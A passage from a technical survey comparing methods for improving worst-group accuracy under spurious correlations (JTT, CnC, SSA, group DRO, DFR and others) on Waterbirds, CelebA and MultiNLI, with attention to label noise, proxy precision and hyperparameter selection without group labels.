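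Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing the groups is too crude a correction for such a mild cue. Removing a cue that helps on only a small part of the data brings a small gain, and balancing has drawbacks. Discarding pairs to make the groups equal in size leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the training set. Sampling the groups equally keeps every pair available, but their best run stopped after about two epochs, when random sampling would have missed about a third of the largest group. Group DRO puts extra weight on a group only while its loss is high, so it can correct for a mild cue without weighting all six groups equally throughout training.

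Nam and colleagues provide a better test of the proxy because they kept the second stage the same. They split the MultiNLI training set by an ERM model's errors, as EIIL's faster version does, and then trained with group DRO, as they did for SSA. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 76.6% for both SSA and group DRO with the true groups. With group DRO as the second stage, replacing the error-based groups with accurate ones therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points.

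SSA still reached 76.5% with labels for only 5% of the validation set, or 4,123 pairs. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports 797 neutral pairs with a negation word in the full validation set. A 5% sample would have about 40, and SSA would train its predictor on half of those. But the predictor only has to learn whether a sentence contains one of four words, which a text search could detect perfectly without any labelled examples. The result shows that accurate groups are valuable on MultiNLI, but not that so few labels would be enough for an attribute that is harder to detect.

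### MultiNLI scores across methods

Newer methods also use a first model's errors in other ways. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, introduced MARLA, which replaces the all-or-nothing error set with a weight for each example. It first trains an ERM model on 80% of the training set. Each example in the remaining 20% then gets a weight proportional to

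$$\exp\big(\gamma\,(1-p_y)\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the ERM model gives the correct label and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favour examples with a low $p_y$. MARLA finds the few directions in the representation along which the weighted examples vary most, and adjusts the class scores only along those directions.

The next table lists worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI for BERT-based models. The ERM column shows the baseline for each comparison. Nam and colleagues take their baseline from Liu and colleagues, as do Li and colleagues, who developed BAM. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) retrains the final layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE) combines several classifiers.

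| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | ERM | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | None | Validation | 67.9% | 72.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| JTT | None | Validation | 67.9% | 68.1% | Li and colleagues |
| JTT | None | Validation | 67.6% | 67.5% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| JTT | None | None | 66.4% | 65.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| BAM | None | Validation | 67.9% | 71.2% | Li and colleagues |
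| BAM | None | None | – | 70.8% | Li and colleagues |
| EIIL, error split | None | Validation | 67.9% | 70.9% | Nam and colleagues |
| AFR | None | Validation | 69.5% | 73.4% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | Validation | 69.5% | 69.6% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | None | 66.4% | 69.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| DPE | None | None | 66.4% | 69.3% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
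| Last-layer retraining | None | None | 66.4% | 63.8% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| SSA | 5% of validation | 5% of validation | 67.9% | 76.5% | Nam and colleagues |
| SSA | Validation | Validation | 67.9% | 76.6% | Nam and colleagues |
| Equal group sampling | Training | Validation | 67.6% | 69.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training | Validation | 67.6% | 78.0% | Idrissi and colleagues |

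Neither re-run that tuned with validation labels reproduced JTT's published gain of 4.7 points over ERM. The optimizer may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained the first model with SGD, whereas Idrissi and colleagues trained BERT with AdamW, which probably produces a first model with fewer and different errors. But Li and colleagues worked from JTT's published code and still gained only 0.2 points, so the optimizer cannot be the whole explanation.

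The methods in the table that rely on a first model's errors score between 65% and 73.4%, as does XRM, at 72.1%. Only group DRO with accurate groups exceeds 76%.

Without any group labels, MARLA raises worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, but only from 66.4% to 69.7% on MultiNLI. Group labels for the validation set do not improve MARLA's result on MultiNLI, but ERM reaches 69.5% when Gourabathina and colleagues use them for tuning, which almost eliminates MARLA's advantage.

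Some of these differences are smaller than the measurement error. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding misleading cues in text classifiers, tested several methods on a different MultiNLI evaluation set. Its worst group has only 87 pairs, so accuracy on that group has a standard error of about 5 points. JTT scored 62.5% on that group and ERM 62.1%, a difference of one correct answer over three runs.

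With RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, ERM scored 71.3% on the same pairs and JTT scored 70.1%. Switching to RoBERTa raised ERM's score by 9 points, about twice JTT's published gain on MultiNLI.

In the same tests, retraining only the final layer of BERT gave just 37.9%, while a fine-tuned variant reached 68.6%. This is probably because a new final layer can only use what the representation already contains, which Gourabathina and colleagues also describe as a limitation of MARLA. The problem depends on the network, since the same retraining gave 70.9% with RoBERTa. The best BERT result in *UNMASK* was 73.9%, from the embedding regularization of Park and colleagues, which trains on group labels.

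### Adding random errors to the attribute labels

The effect of precision is hard to isolate on MultiNLI, because even perfect groups help little when the second stage is upweighting. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on coloured digits with a 99.5% correlation between colour and class. They gave JTT and CnC the true colour labels instead of a first model's predictions, then, with probability $p$, replaced each label with a random one. JTT upweighted the images whose colour label did not match their class.

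Precision and recall here refer to all the images that break the colour correlation. The table's estimates assume that each replacement label is equally likely to be any of the five colours.

| Labels randomized | Precision | Recall | JTT, worst group | CnC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 39% | 99.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 98% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
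| 25% | 2% | 95% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Randomizing a quarter of the labels hardly affects recall. An image that breaks the correlation drops out of the flagged set only if its new label matches its colour, which has a 5% chance. But the noise also flags about 20% of the majority images, and there are 199 times as many of those. Precision falls to 2%, and JTT loses 34.8 points. With this flagged set, no upweight factor could lower the share of images with matching colours below about 98%.

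JTT still has much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, which scores 0.0%. Even at 2% precision, images that break the correlation are almost five times as common in the flagged set as in the training set, which is enough to make a large difference on a dataset with such a strong correlation.

CnC also deteriorates, but more slowly. Its lead over JTT grows from 2.2 points with perfect labels to 9.6 points with 25% of labels randomized, though the size of the lead is uncertain because the standard deviations are about 7 points at that noise level. Noise hurts CnC because about 98% of the positives for a typical majority image would actually have the same colour as that image, and comparing them would not discourage the network from using colour.

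The match rates given earlier for CnC's real first models, 94.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA, are weak evidence of precision or recall. A classifier that labeled every bird correctly would match the background about as often on Waterbirds, but its recall would be zero.

The proxy's 84.0% accuracy on CelebA is compatible with low precision. If it were equally accurate in every group, it would correctly identify about 1,165 blond men but also mistake about 3,660 blond women for men, so only 24% of the blond people it labelled as men would be men. CnC still came within 0.4 points of its score with the true attribute, so precision around this level may be enough on CelebA.

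### Whether recall matters more than precision

Kumar argued in August 2026 that recall matters more than precision for rebalancing, because wrongly giving a majority image extra weight does little harm, while a missed minority image stays underweighted. Kumar's blurring test flagged 462 Waterbirds images, 169 of them from the minority groups, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Rebalancing with these flags still produced most of the gain in worst-group accuracy that rebalancing with the true groups did.

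Kumar did not vary precision and recall separately, however, and the results for the two minority groups even point slightly the other way. Kumar's method rebalances flagged and unflagged images within each class, so precision can be calculated for each class too. The last three columns show test accuracy:

| Minority group | Recall | Precision within class | ERM | Kumar's flags | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
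| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 51% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 34% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |

Recall is almost the same for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but precision is lower for landbirds on water. Landbirds on water gained only 3.2 of the 11.9 points that using the true groups would have added, while waterbirds on land gained 23.5 of 28.5. This is consistent with precision mattering, though the groups differ in other ways and a single run could produce such a difference by chance.

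SSA provides better support for Kumar's claim. Nam and colleagues report how accurately its predictor recognised the background in each Waterbirds group, so we can estimate precision and recall over both minority groups. In the next table, the JTT row comes from the error set reconstructed earlier. The last column gives the score from the same study when the second stage used the true groups.

| Proxy on Waterbirds | Precision | Recall | Second stage | Worst group | With true groups |
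|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, 10% of validation labels | 40% | 96% | Group DRO | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | 27% | 94% | Group DRO | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| Kumar's flags | 37% | 70% | Equal sampling | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| JTT's error set | 46% | 49% | Upweighting | 86.7% | 75.9% |

With 10% of the validation labels, SSA has about the same precision as Kumar's flags but much higher recall, and its worst-group accuracy is 0.3 points lower than with the true groups, compared with 5.0 points lower for Kumar's flags. Even at 27% precision, SSA loses only 2.1 points. Some of the difference may come from group DRO, but high recall seems to make up for many false positives on Waterbirds.

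JTT is an exception to this pattern. Upweighting its error set gives much higher worst-group accuracy than upweighting the true minority groups, even though the error set has modest precision and recall. Its false positives are mostly waterbirds, which help balance the classes, but precision and recall don't reflect this benefit because they count every false positive equally.

The MultiNLI results are weaker evidence against Kumar's claim than they first seem. JTT's recall on the worst group is 67.1%, close to that of Kumar's flags, yet the re-runs found almost no gain. But even equal sampling of the true groups gained only 2 points over ERM, so low precision cannot be the only obstacle.

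The coloured digits are stronger evidence against a general rule. JTT scored 78.4% with true labels, so upweighting works on this dataset, but at 95% recall the false positives alone lowered the score to 43.6%.

How much damage false positives do depends on how rare the minority groups are. If minority examples make up a share $\pi$ of the data and the proxy wrongly flags a fraction $F$ of the majority examples, then

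$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

SSA with 5% of the labels wrongly flags about 13% of the majority images on Waterbirds, where $\pi$ is 5%, but still has 27% precision. The same error rate on the coloured digits, where $\pi$ is 0.5%, would reduce precision to about 3%. On MultiNLI, exceptions to the cue are 1.7% of the data, and JTT's first model wrongly flags 29% of the remaining sentence pairs. To reach 27% precision at its current recall, it could wrongly flag only about 2.5% of them, so it would have to classify nearly all of them correctly.

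## Choosing hyperparameters when group labels are scarce

JTT and CnC both have several hyperparameters, and a bad choice can lose more accuracy than the method gains. The published results use settings chosen with group labels in the validation set.

### What to search

For JTT, the search works as follows:

1. Train a first model for each candidate pair of learning rate and weight decay, and save its training errors at each candidate stopping epoch $T$.
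2. For each error set and each candidate upweight factor, train a final model with the same learning rate and weight decay.
3. After every epoch of the second stage, measure accuracy on each validation group.
4. Across all final models and all epochs, keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

Liu and colleagues searched these values:

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
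| Learning rate, weight decay | 0.001, 0.0001; 0.0001, 0.1; or 0.00001, 1 | 0.0001, 0.0001; 0.0001, 0.01; or 0.00001, 0.1 | 0.00002, none |
| First-model epochs $T$ | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum | SGD or AdamW, separately for each stage |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 32 |
| Longest second stage | 300 epochs | 50 epochs | 5 epochs |

With upweight factors of 4, 5 and 6, the MultiNLI search covers 24 combinations. With nine error sets on Waterbirds, each upweight factor adds nine final models and up to 2,700 possible stopping epochs. The search selected $T = 60$ for Waterbirds, the largest value on the list. A separate test with longer first stages showed that accuracy drops beyond 60 epochs, which suggests the list didn't need larger values.

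Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying upweight factors of 4, 5, 6, 20, 50 and 100 on every dataset and varying the learning rate, weight decay and batch size independently. On Waterbirds, there were 1,890 combinations for JTT and 105 for ERM, but they tried 50 random combinations for each method. The search therefore covered a much smaller share of JTT's combinations, which may partly explain why JTT barely beat ERM in their tests.

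Their best JTT run on Waterbirds used a learning rate 100 times larger than the one Liu and colleagues chose, and a weight decay 10,000 times smaller. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, 1.1 points lower. Very different settings can evidently work about equally well, but the values used in a run have to suit each other, so copying a single value from a paper is risky. On CelebA, five repeat runs with JTT's best settings had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so even good settings can look bad in a single run.

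CnC also requires choosing the temperature, the numbers of positives and negatives, and the weight of the contrastive loss. The weight probably needs little tuning, since a wide range of values gave similar results on coloured digits. For the rest, the published values given earlier are sensible starting points. A wide search would be slow, since each second stage takes 32 hours on CelebA and 24 combinations would occupy a single GPU for about a month.

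### Tuning for average accuracy

Without group labels, the obvious alternative is to keep the model with the highest average validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this for three methods that train without group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group | Waterbirds: tuned for average | CelebA: tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average |
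|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. All three methods score below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2%, although those ERM scores also come from tuning with group labels.

Idrissi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they tuned both JTT and ERM on worst-group accuracy and then on average accuracy. Switching to average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, by 19.7 points for JTT and 15.6 for ERM. JTT had been slightly ahead, but the switch left it at 54.4% and ERM at 57.9%. Even group DRO, which has group labels for the whole training set, lost 14.9 points.

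Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA images, so raising their accuracy from 40.6% to 81.1% adds only about a third of a point to average accuracy. But the JTT model with the best worst-group accuracy has an average 7.6 points below ERM's, so tuning for average accuracy will reject it in favour of a model closer to ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically selected weaker weight decay and longer training, both of which make it easier for the final model to memorise the minority examples.

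### How small the validation set can be

As the comparison with SSA showed, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is enough to tune JTT, but a twentieth is not. (The caption of the results table from Liu and colleagues attributes the drop to CelebA, where the score actually rose slightly.)

The next table estimates how many waterbirds on land remain at each size, assuming a random sample. The standard error is for a model whose true accuracy on that group is 86.7%.

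| Share of validation set | Images | Waterbirds on land | Standard error | JTT's worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 133 | 2.9 points | 86.7% |
| One fifth | 240 | 27 | 6.5 points | 84.0% |
| One tenth | 119 | 13 | 9.4 points | 86.9% |
| One twentieth | 60 | 7 | 12.8 points | 76.0% |

With seven images, group accuracy can only change in steps of 14 points. If a model gets six of the seven right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 42% to almost 100%.

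Suppose two models have true accuracies of 87% and 75% and make independent errors. On seven images, the worse model scores higher 17% of the time and ties 24% of the time. On 133 images, it scores higher less than 1% of the time. A real search compares far more than two models, so the top score is more likely to be due to luck.

JTT's 86.9% with 13 waterbirds on land looks partly lucky. On CelebA, JTT's score did not drop even with a twentieth of the validation set, which should contain about eight blond men. Its identical scores at the three larger sizes suggest that the search chose the same model each time. Perhaps good and bad settings perform so differently on CelebA that even a very noisy measurement can separate them.

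The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set help too. With the training proportions, a sample of 60 images would on average contain fewer than one waterbird on land. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 45 images from the worst group. Finding that many waterbirds on land with the training proportions would mean checking the backgrounds of about 900 waterbirds.

### Using class accuracy instead

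Class labels are always available, so one option is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Another is the rule that Li and colleagues proposed with BAM, which is to stop training when the classes have the most similar accuracies. For $C$ classes, they average the difference over all pairs:

$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\text{Acc}(\text{class } i) - \text{Acc}(\text{class } j)\big|$$

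They prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\epsilon$, then ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$. This follows because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. The converse is false, and the pure background rule for Waterbirds is a counterexample:

| Score of the background rule | Validation set with training proportions | Actual validation set |
|---|---|---|
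| Average accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| ClassDiff | under 0.1 points | under 0.1 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |

The background rule has a nearly perfect ClassDiff on both sets. Worst-class accuracy reveals the problem only when the validation set has enough minority examples. Ordinary ERM would also score well on ClassDiff. With balanced backgrounds, the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report give class accuracies of 86.3% for landbirds and 84.5% for waterbirds, less than 2 points apart, while worst-group accuracy is 72.6%.

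Even so, the rule worked well in practice for choosing among models in BAM's or JTT's second stage. These are worst-group test accuracies from Li and colleagues' own runs:

| Dataset | JTT: group labels | JTT: ClassDiff | BAM: group labels | BAM: ClassDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
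| CivilComments | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Either method loses about 1 point on average, while JTT loses 20 or more when tuned for average accuracy. This is likely because upweighting the error set already pushes the model away from the background rule, so the only remaining choice is when to stop. Li and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between ClassDiff and worst-group accuracy during the second stage, both on all four datasets and on artificial datasets with various class and group imbalances. They add that the relationship does not hold when ClassDiff only fluctuates around one value.

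The experiment still depended indirectly on group labels, however. Li and colleagues took general settings such as the learning rate and weight decay from earlier work, mainly JTT, which had used group labels to choose them. Someone working with a new dataset would not have these settings. BAM has an advantage here because one of its own settings, $\lambda$, hardly matters. Changing $\lambda$, which controls the strength of the per-example corrections, from 0.5 to 100 kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds between 88.5% and 89.5%.

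The evidence on relying on class labels alone is less encouraging. When Pezeshki and colleagues used class labels in place of group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged 67.3% over the same four datasets, compared with 80.4% with the groups inferred by XRM and 80.6% with the human group labels. They did this for training as well as model selection, so only part of the 13-point gap comes from choosing the wrong model.

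### Inferring groups in the validation set

A biased model can also sort the validation images into approximate groups. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, used this approach in a method called uLA. They start with a network pretrained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. They freeze it and train only a linear classifier on top. This simple classifier tends to rely on the spurious attribute, so its predictions $\hat b$ stand in for the missing labels. Each pair of true class $y$ and prediction $\hat b$ defines an inferred validation group $S_{y,\hat b}$, and the selection score is

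$$\min_{y,\,\hat b}\; \text{accuracy on } S_{y,\hat b}$$

If the classifier's predictions matched the backgrounds exactly, the background rule would score 0%, as it should. For tasks with many classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues average over the inferred groups instead of taking the minimum.

The same predictions also help train the final model. During training, uLA adds $\eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat b)$ to the model's score for each class, where $\hat p$ comes from the training data and $\eta$ sets the strength. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds. If the predictions identified the background perfectly, the added term would put "waterbird" about 1.7 ahead of "landbird" on these images when $\eta = 1$. This term already accounts for the background, so the network learns the rest. uLA drops the term at test time.

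Without any group labels, uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A related method that also corrects the class scores, but uses group labels for tuning, scored 90.5% and 88.1%. The 1.6-point difference on CelebA is smaller than uLA's standard deviation there, which was 3.7 points. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, as in earlier methods.

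The selection score's reliability depended on how Tsirigotis and colleagues trained the biased model. On photographs with artificial corruptions, the score's correlation with test accuracy averaged over the true groups was 0.82 with self-supervised pretraining and 0.69 with ordinary supervised training, though the confidence intervals overlap. They explain that a supervised network may fit the training set completely, which makes the score little more than ordinary validation accuracy. JTT has the same problem when its first model trains for too long, because its error set ends up empty.

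*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing hyperparameters by worst environment accuracy. Its method, EVaLS, starts from a trained ERM model and splits the validation set in half. It retrains the final layer on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from one half. It then uses EIIL to divide the other half into two environments, splits each environment by class, and selects $k$ and the other hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst of the resulting parts.

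These environments are only a rough substitute for groups. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples in a class differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points, whereas a perfect split would give 100. If minority examples made up 10% of one environment and 39% of the other, a model that classifies birds by background would have a worst-environment accuracy of 61%, instead of the 0% it would have under a perfect split. It would still rank below a model that recognises the birds, but smaller differences between models would be harder to see.

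Ghaznavi and colleagues found that an even cruder split was fairly effective in several cases. They put a random linear layer on top of the trained network and separated the examples this layer classified correctly from those it misclassified. They present EVaLS without group labels on image datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, but for MultiNLI and CivilComments they highlight a version that uses group labels for model selection.

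Group labels can also lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters if they cover only one of several spurious attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each image has an object to classify at the top and a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing at the bottom. Both the colour and the type of picture were spurious, but only the type was labelled. Methods that used less group information were more robust to the two attributes together. High worst-group accuracy on the labelled attribute does not show that a model is robust to the unlabelled one.

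### When each minority group has two validation images

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested model selection under much harsher conditions. They tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions, but not JTT or CnC. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They selected models by the average of the four group accuracies.

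With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 30% of a minority group will classify both images correctly 9% of the time. If a search includes 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 85%.

Validation scores greatly overestimated test performance in several experiments. On one version of a dataset of tissue images, an uncorrected ERM model averaged 75.0% over the validation groups and 55.3% over the test groups. When one correction method was tested on a CelebA task, the validation score was highest with the correction applied in the first layer of the network, but test accuracy was highest with it in the sixth. The two scores followed each other more closely on simple artificial images of squares.

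A medical dataset of ovarian follicles had more validation images, with roughly a dozen in its smallest group. Delzer and Bender still call the link between validation and test scores fragile for one method, although the model with the best validation score also did best on the test set. When they replaced the true group labels with inferred ones, the link disappeared, and choosing a model by its validation score was little better than choosing at random.

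Delzer and Bender inferred these labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. On a smile-recognition task where the spurious attribute was the opacity of a watermark, this assigned 30 images to one minority group. Only six of them (20%) belonged there, and the true group had ten images. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, but when gender was the spurious attribute, they could not obtain usable labels. Automatic clustering rarely worked on any dataset, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand.

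Wrong labels in the validation set can lead the search to choose a worse model even when training has produced a good one. On the smile task, one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores had a test accuracy close to the best result with true labels, but the search chose a much worse model because of the mislabelled validation images.

One of the methods selected hyperparameters using a teacher instead of group labels. It alters each image until the model's prediction changes, and the teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. The more often the teacher agrees, the higher the model's score. This method had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine experiments. The teacher in these tests was a classifier trained on balanced data, but in practice an expert would have to judge the altered images.

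## Comparison with class balancing and last-layer retraining

JTT and CnC both train a full network twice, and each extra combination of settings in the search requires at least one more full run. Two alternatives take less compute because they train a full network only once. One balances the classes during ordinary training, and the other retrains only the final layer of an ERM model.

### A re-run with equal tuning

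Idrissi and colleagues compared JTT with six other methods under the same tuning budget. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each with five random seeds. They then kept the combination and stopping epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

Four of the methods are simple ways to balance the data. Class reweighting draws training examples so that every class is equally common in an average batch. Class subsampling discards examples before training until every class is as small as the smallest. Group reweighting and group subsampling do the same with groups, so they need group labels for the whole training set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy and the median training time per epoch.

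| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 39 |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.8% | 74 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 51.2% | 19 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 5 |
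| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 39 |

Class reweighting does about as well as JTT on Waterbirds and CivilComments and 7.3 points better on CelebA, and each epoch takes roughly half as long. On Waterbirds, its best run also stopped earlier, after about 109 epochs compared with about 289 for JTT's.

The CelebA difference is less reliable than it looks, because JTT's score there varied so much between runs. In a significance test, the methods that used no group labels on the training data were indistinguishable, except that class subsampling did worse on CivilComments. The re-run therefore found no detectable accuracy gain from JTT's extra training over class reweighting, at least with 50 random draws from JTT's larger set of possible settings. It also does not show that class reweighting is more accurate than JTT.

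On Waterbirds, group subsampling keeps 56 images from each group, 224 in all, and still beats every method that trains on the full 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues take this as a sign that either these benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the images that subsampling discards.

### Why balancing the classes helps

The rarer class made up most of JTT's error set on all three of these datasets, so JTT rebalanced the classes as a side effect, while class reweighting does so directly. The next table compares the resulting mix of groups on Waterbirds. The middle column is calculated from the group counts, and the last column repeats the earlier estimate for JTT.

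| Group | Original share | After class reweighting | After JTT's upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 47.5% | 12.9% |

Class reweighting doubles the share of waterbirds on land, ERM's worst group, and removes the advantage of guessing "landbird" when an image is ambiguous. But the background still matches the bird type in 95% of the reweighted data. JTT changes both the class balance and how often the background matches the bird type.

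The overlap between JTT and class balancing is clearest on CivilComments, where JTT gained 6.5 points over ERM in the re-run and class reweighting gained 6.2. Similar gains would be expected if JTT's first model labels almost every comment "non-toxic". On Waterbirds and CelebA, JTT gained essentially nothing over ERM in the re-run, so there was no gain for class balancing to explain.

Discarding data works differently from reweighting it. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers that separate the training data with the widest possible margin. With a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. If the feature follows a bell curve in each class, the most extreme of 3,500 examples is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from its class average, compared with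 2.3 for the most extreme of 56. The boundary therefore shifts about 0.6 standard deviations towards the small class, and cutting the large class to 56 examples removes this shift.

Reweighting cannot do this because it leaves the same examples at the edges. If the feature has hard limits instead of tails, both classes extend about equally far, so subsampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups of unequal size within balanced classes, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it.

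The re-run fits this account. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while every other method lost between 6.5 and 12.

Subsampling by class has a drawback that subsampling by group avoids. On Waterbirds it keeps about 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. This may explain why subsampling by class scored below plain ERM on that dataset.

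### How much the ERM baseline moves

The 85.5% for plain ERM matters more than any comparison between the balancing methods. Liu and colleagues report 72.6% for ERM on the same dataset, and Zhang and colleagues report 62.6%. The choice of baseline changes the apparent gain from every other method:

| Published Waterbirds score | Gain over 62.6% | Gain over 72.6% | Gain over 85.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
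| JTT, 86.7% | 24.1 points | 14.1 points | 1.2 points |
| CnC, 88.5% | 25.9 points | 15.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Group DRO, 91.4% | 28.8 points | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

The five best ERM combinations in the re-run scored between 79.4% and 85.6%, all well above 72.6%, so the high baseline doesn't depend on one lucky combination of settings. They used very small batches, four images on average, which may partly explain the scores. On CelebA, ERM reached 79.7%, compared with the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report. All five of the best combinations there had a weight decay of 0.1, the same strong penalty JTT uses on that dataset, so some of JTT's published gain on CelebA may come from regularisation that also helps ERM.

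ERM reaches these scores only when its settings are chosen using group labels. JTT and CnC also need group labels to choose their settings, so the comparison is fair.

The origin of the 62.6% is unclear. It may be a one-digit typing error, since an appendix to Correct-n-Contrast attributes its ERM figures on Waterbirds to Liu and colleagues, and both papers give the same average accuracy, 97.3%. But a separate run seems at least as likely. The results table marks scores taken from other papers with a star, and the ERM scores have none. They also have standard deviations, which Liu and colleagues do not give. The JTT score in the same table has no star either, and it differs from the published one (83.8% against 86.7%).

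Han and Zou's ERM baselines for GIC are 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA, the same as in the CnC table, so the numbers have probably been copied from one paper to another.

### ERM networks already represent the bird

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). The method is based on an experiment in which ERM models were trained on several versions of Waterbirds, and each was then tested on ordinary test images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

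| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background isn't misleading, a model trained on the usual 95% correlation recognises birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. Even the model trained without minority examples scores 94.0%. So the network has learned to represent the bird, and it makes errors because its final layer gives too much weight to the background.

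These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the bird features. A second experiment therefore used small networks trained from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which was the spurious attribute. The network had to classify the bottom half, which showed a 7 or 9 in one dataset, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck in the third. When the top digit always matched the class in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier on the network's representation could still recover the intended feature well for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the top digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, the new classifier could recover the intended feature well in all three datasets.

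DFR uses this as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. From the validation set, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
4. Fit a new final layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting layers.

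On Waterbirds, each balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images. DFR's only hyperparameter is the strength of the penalty, tuned by fitting on one half of the validation set and checking on the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

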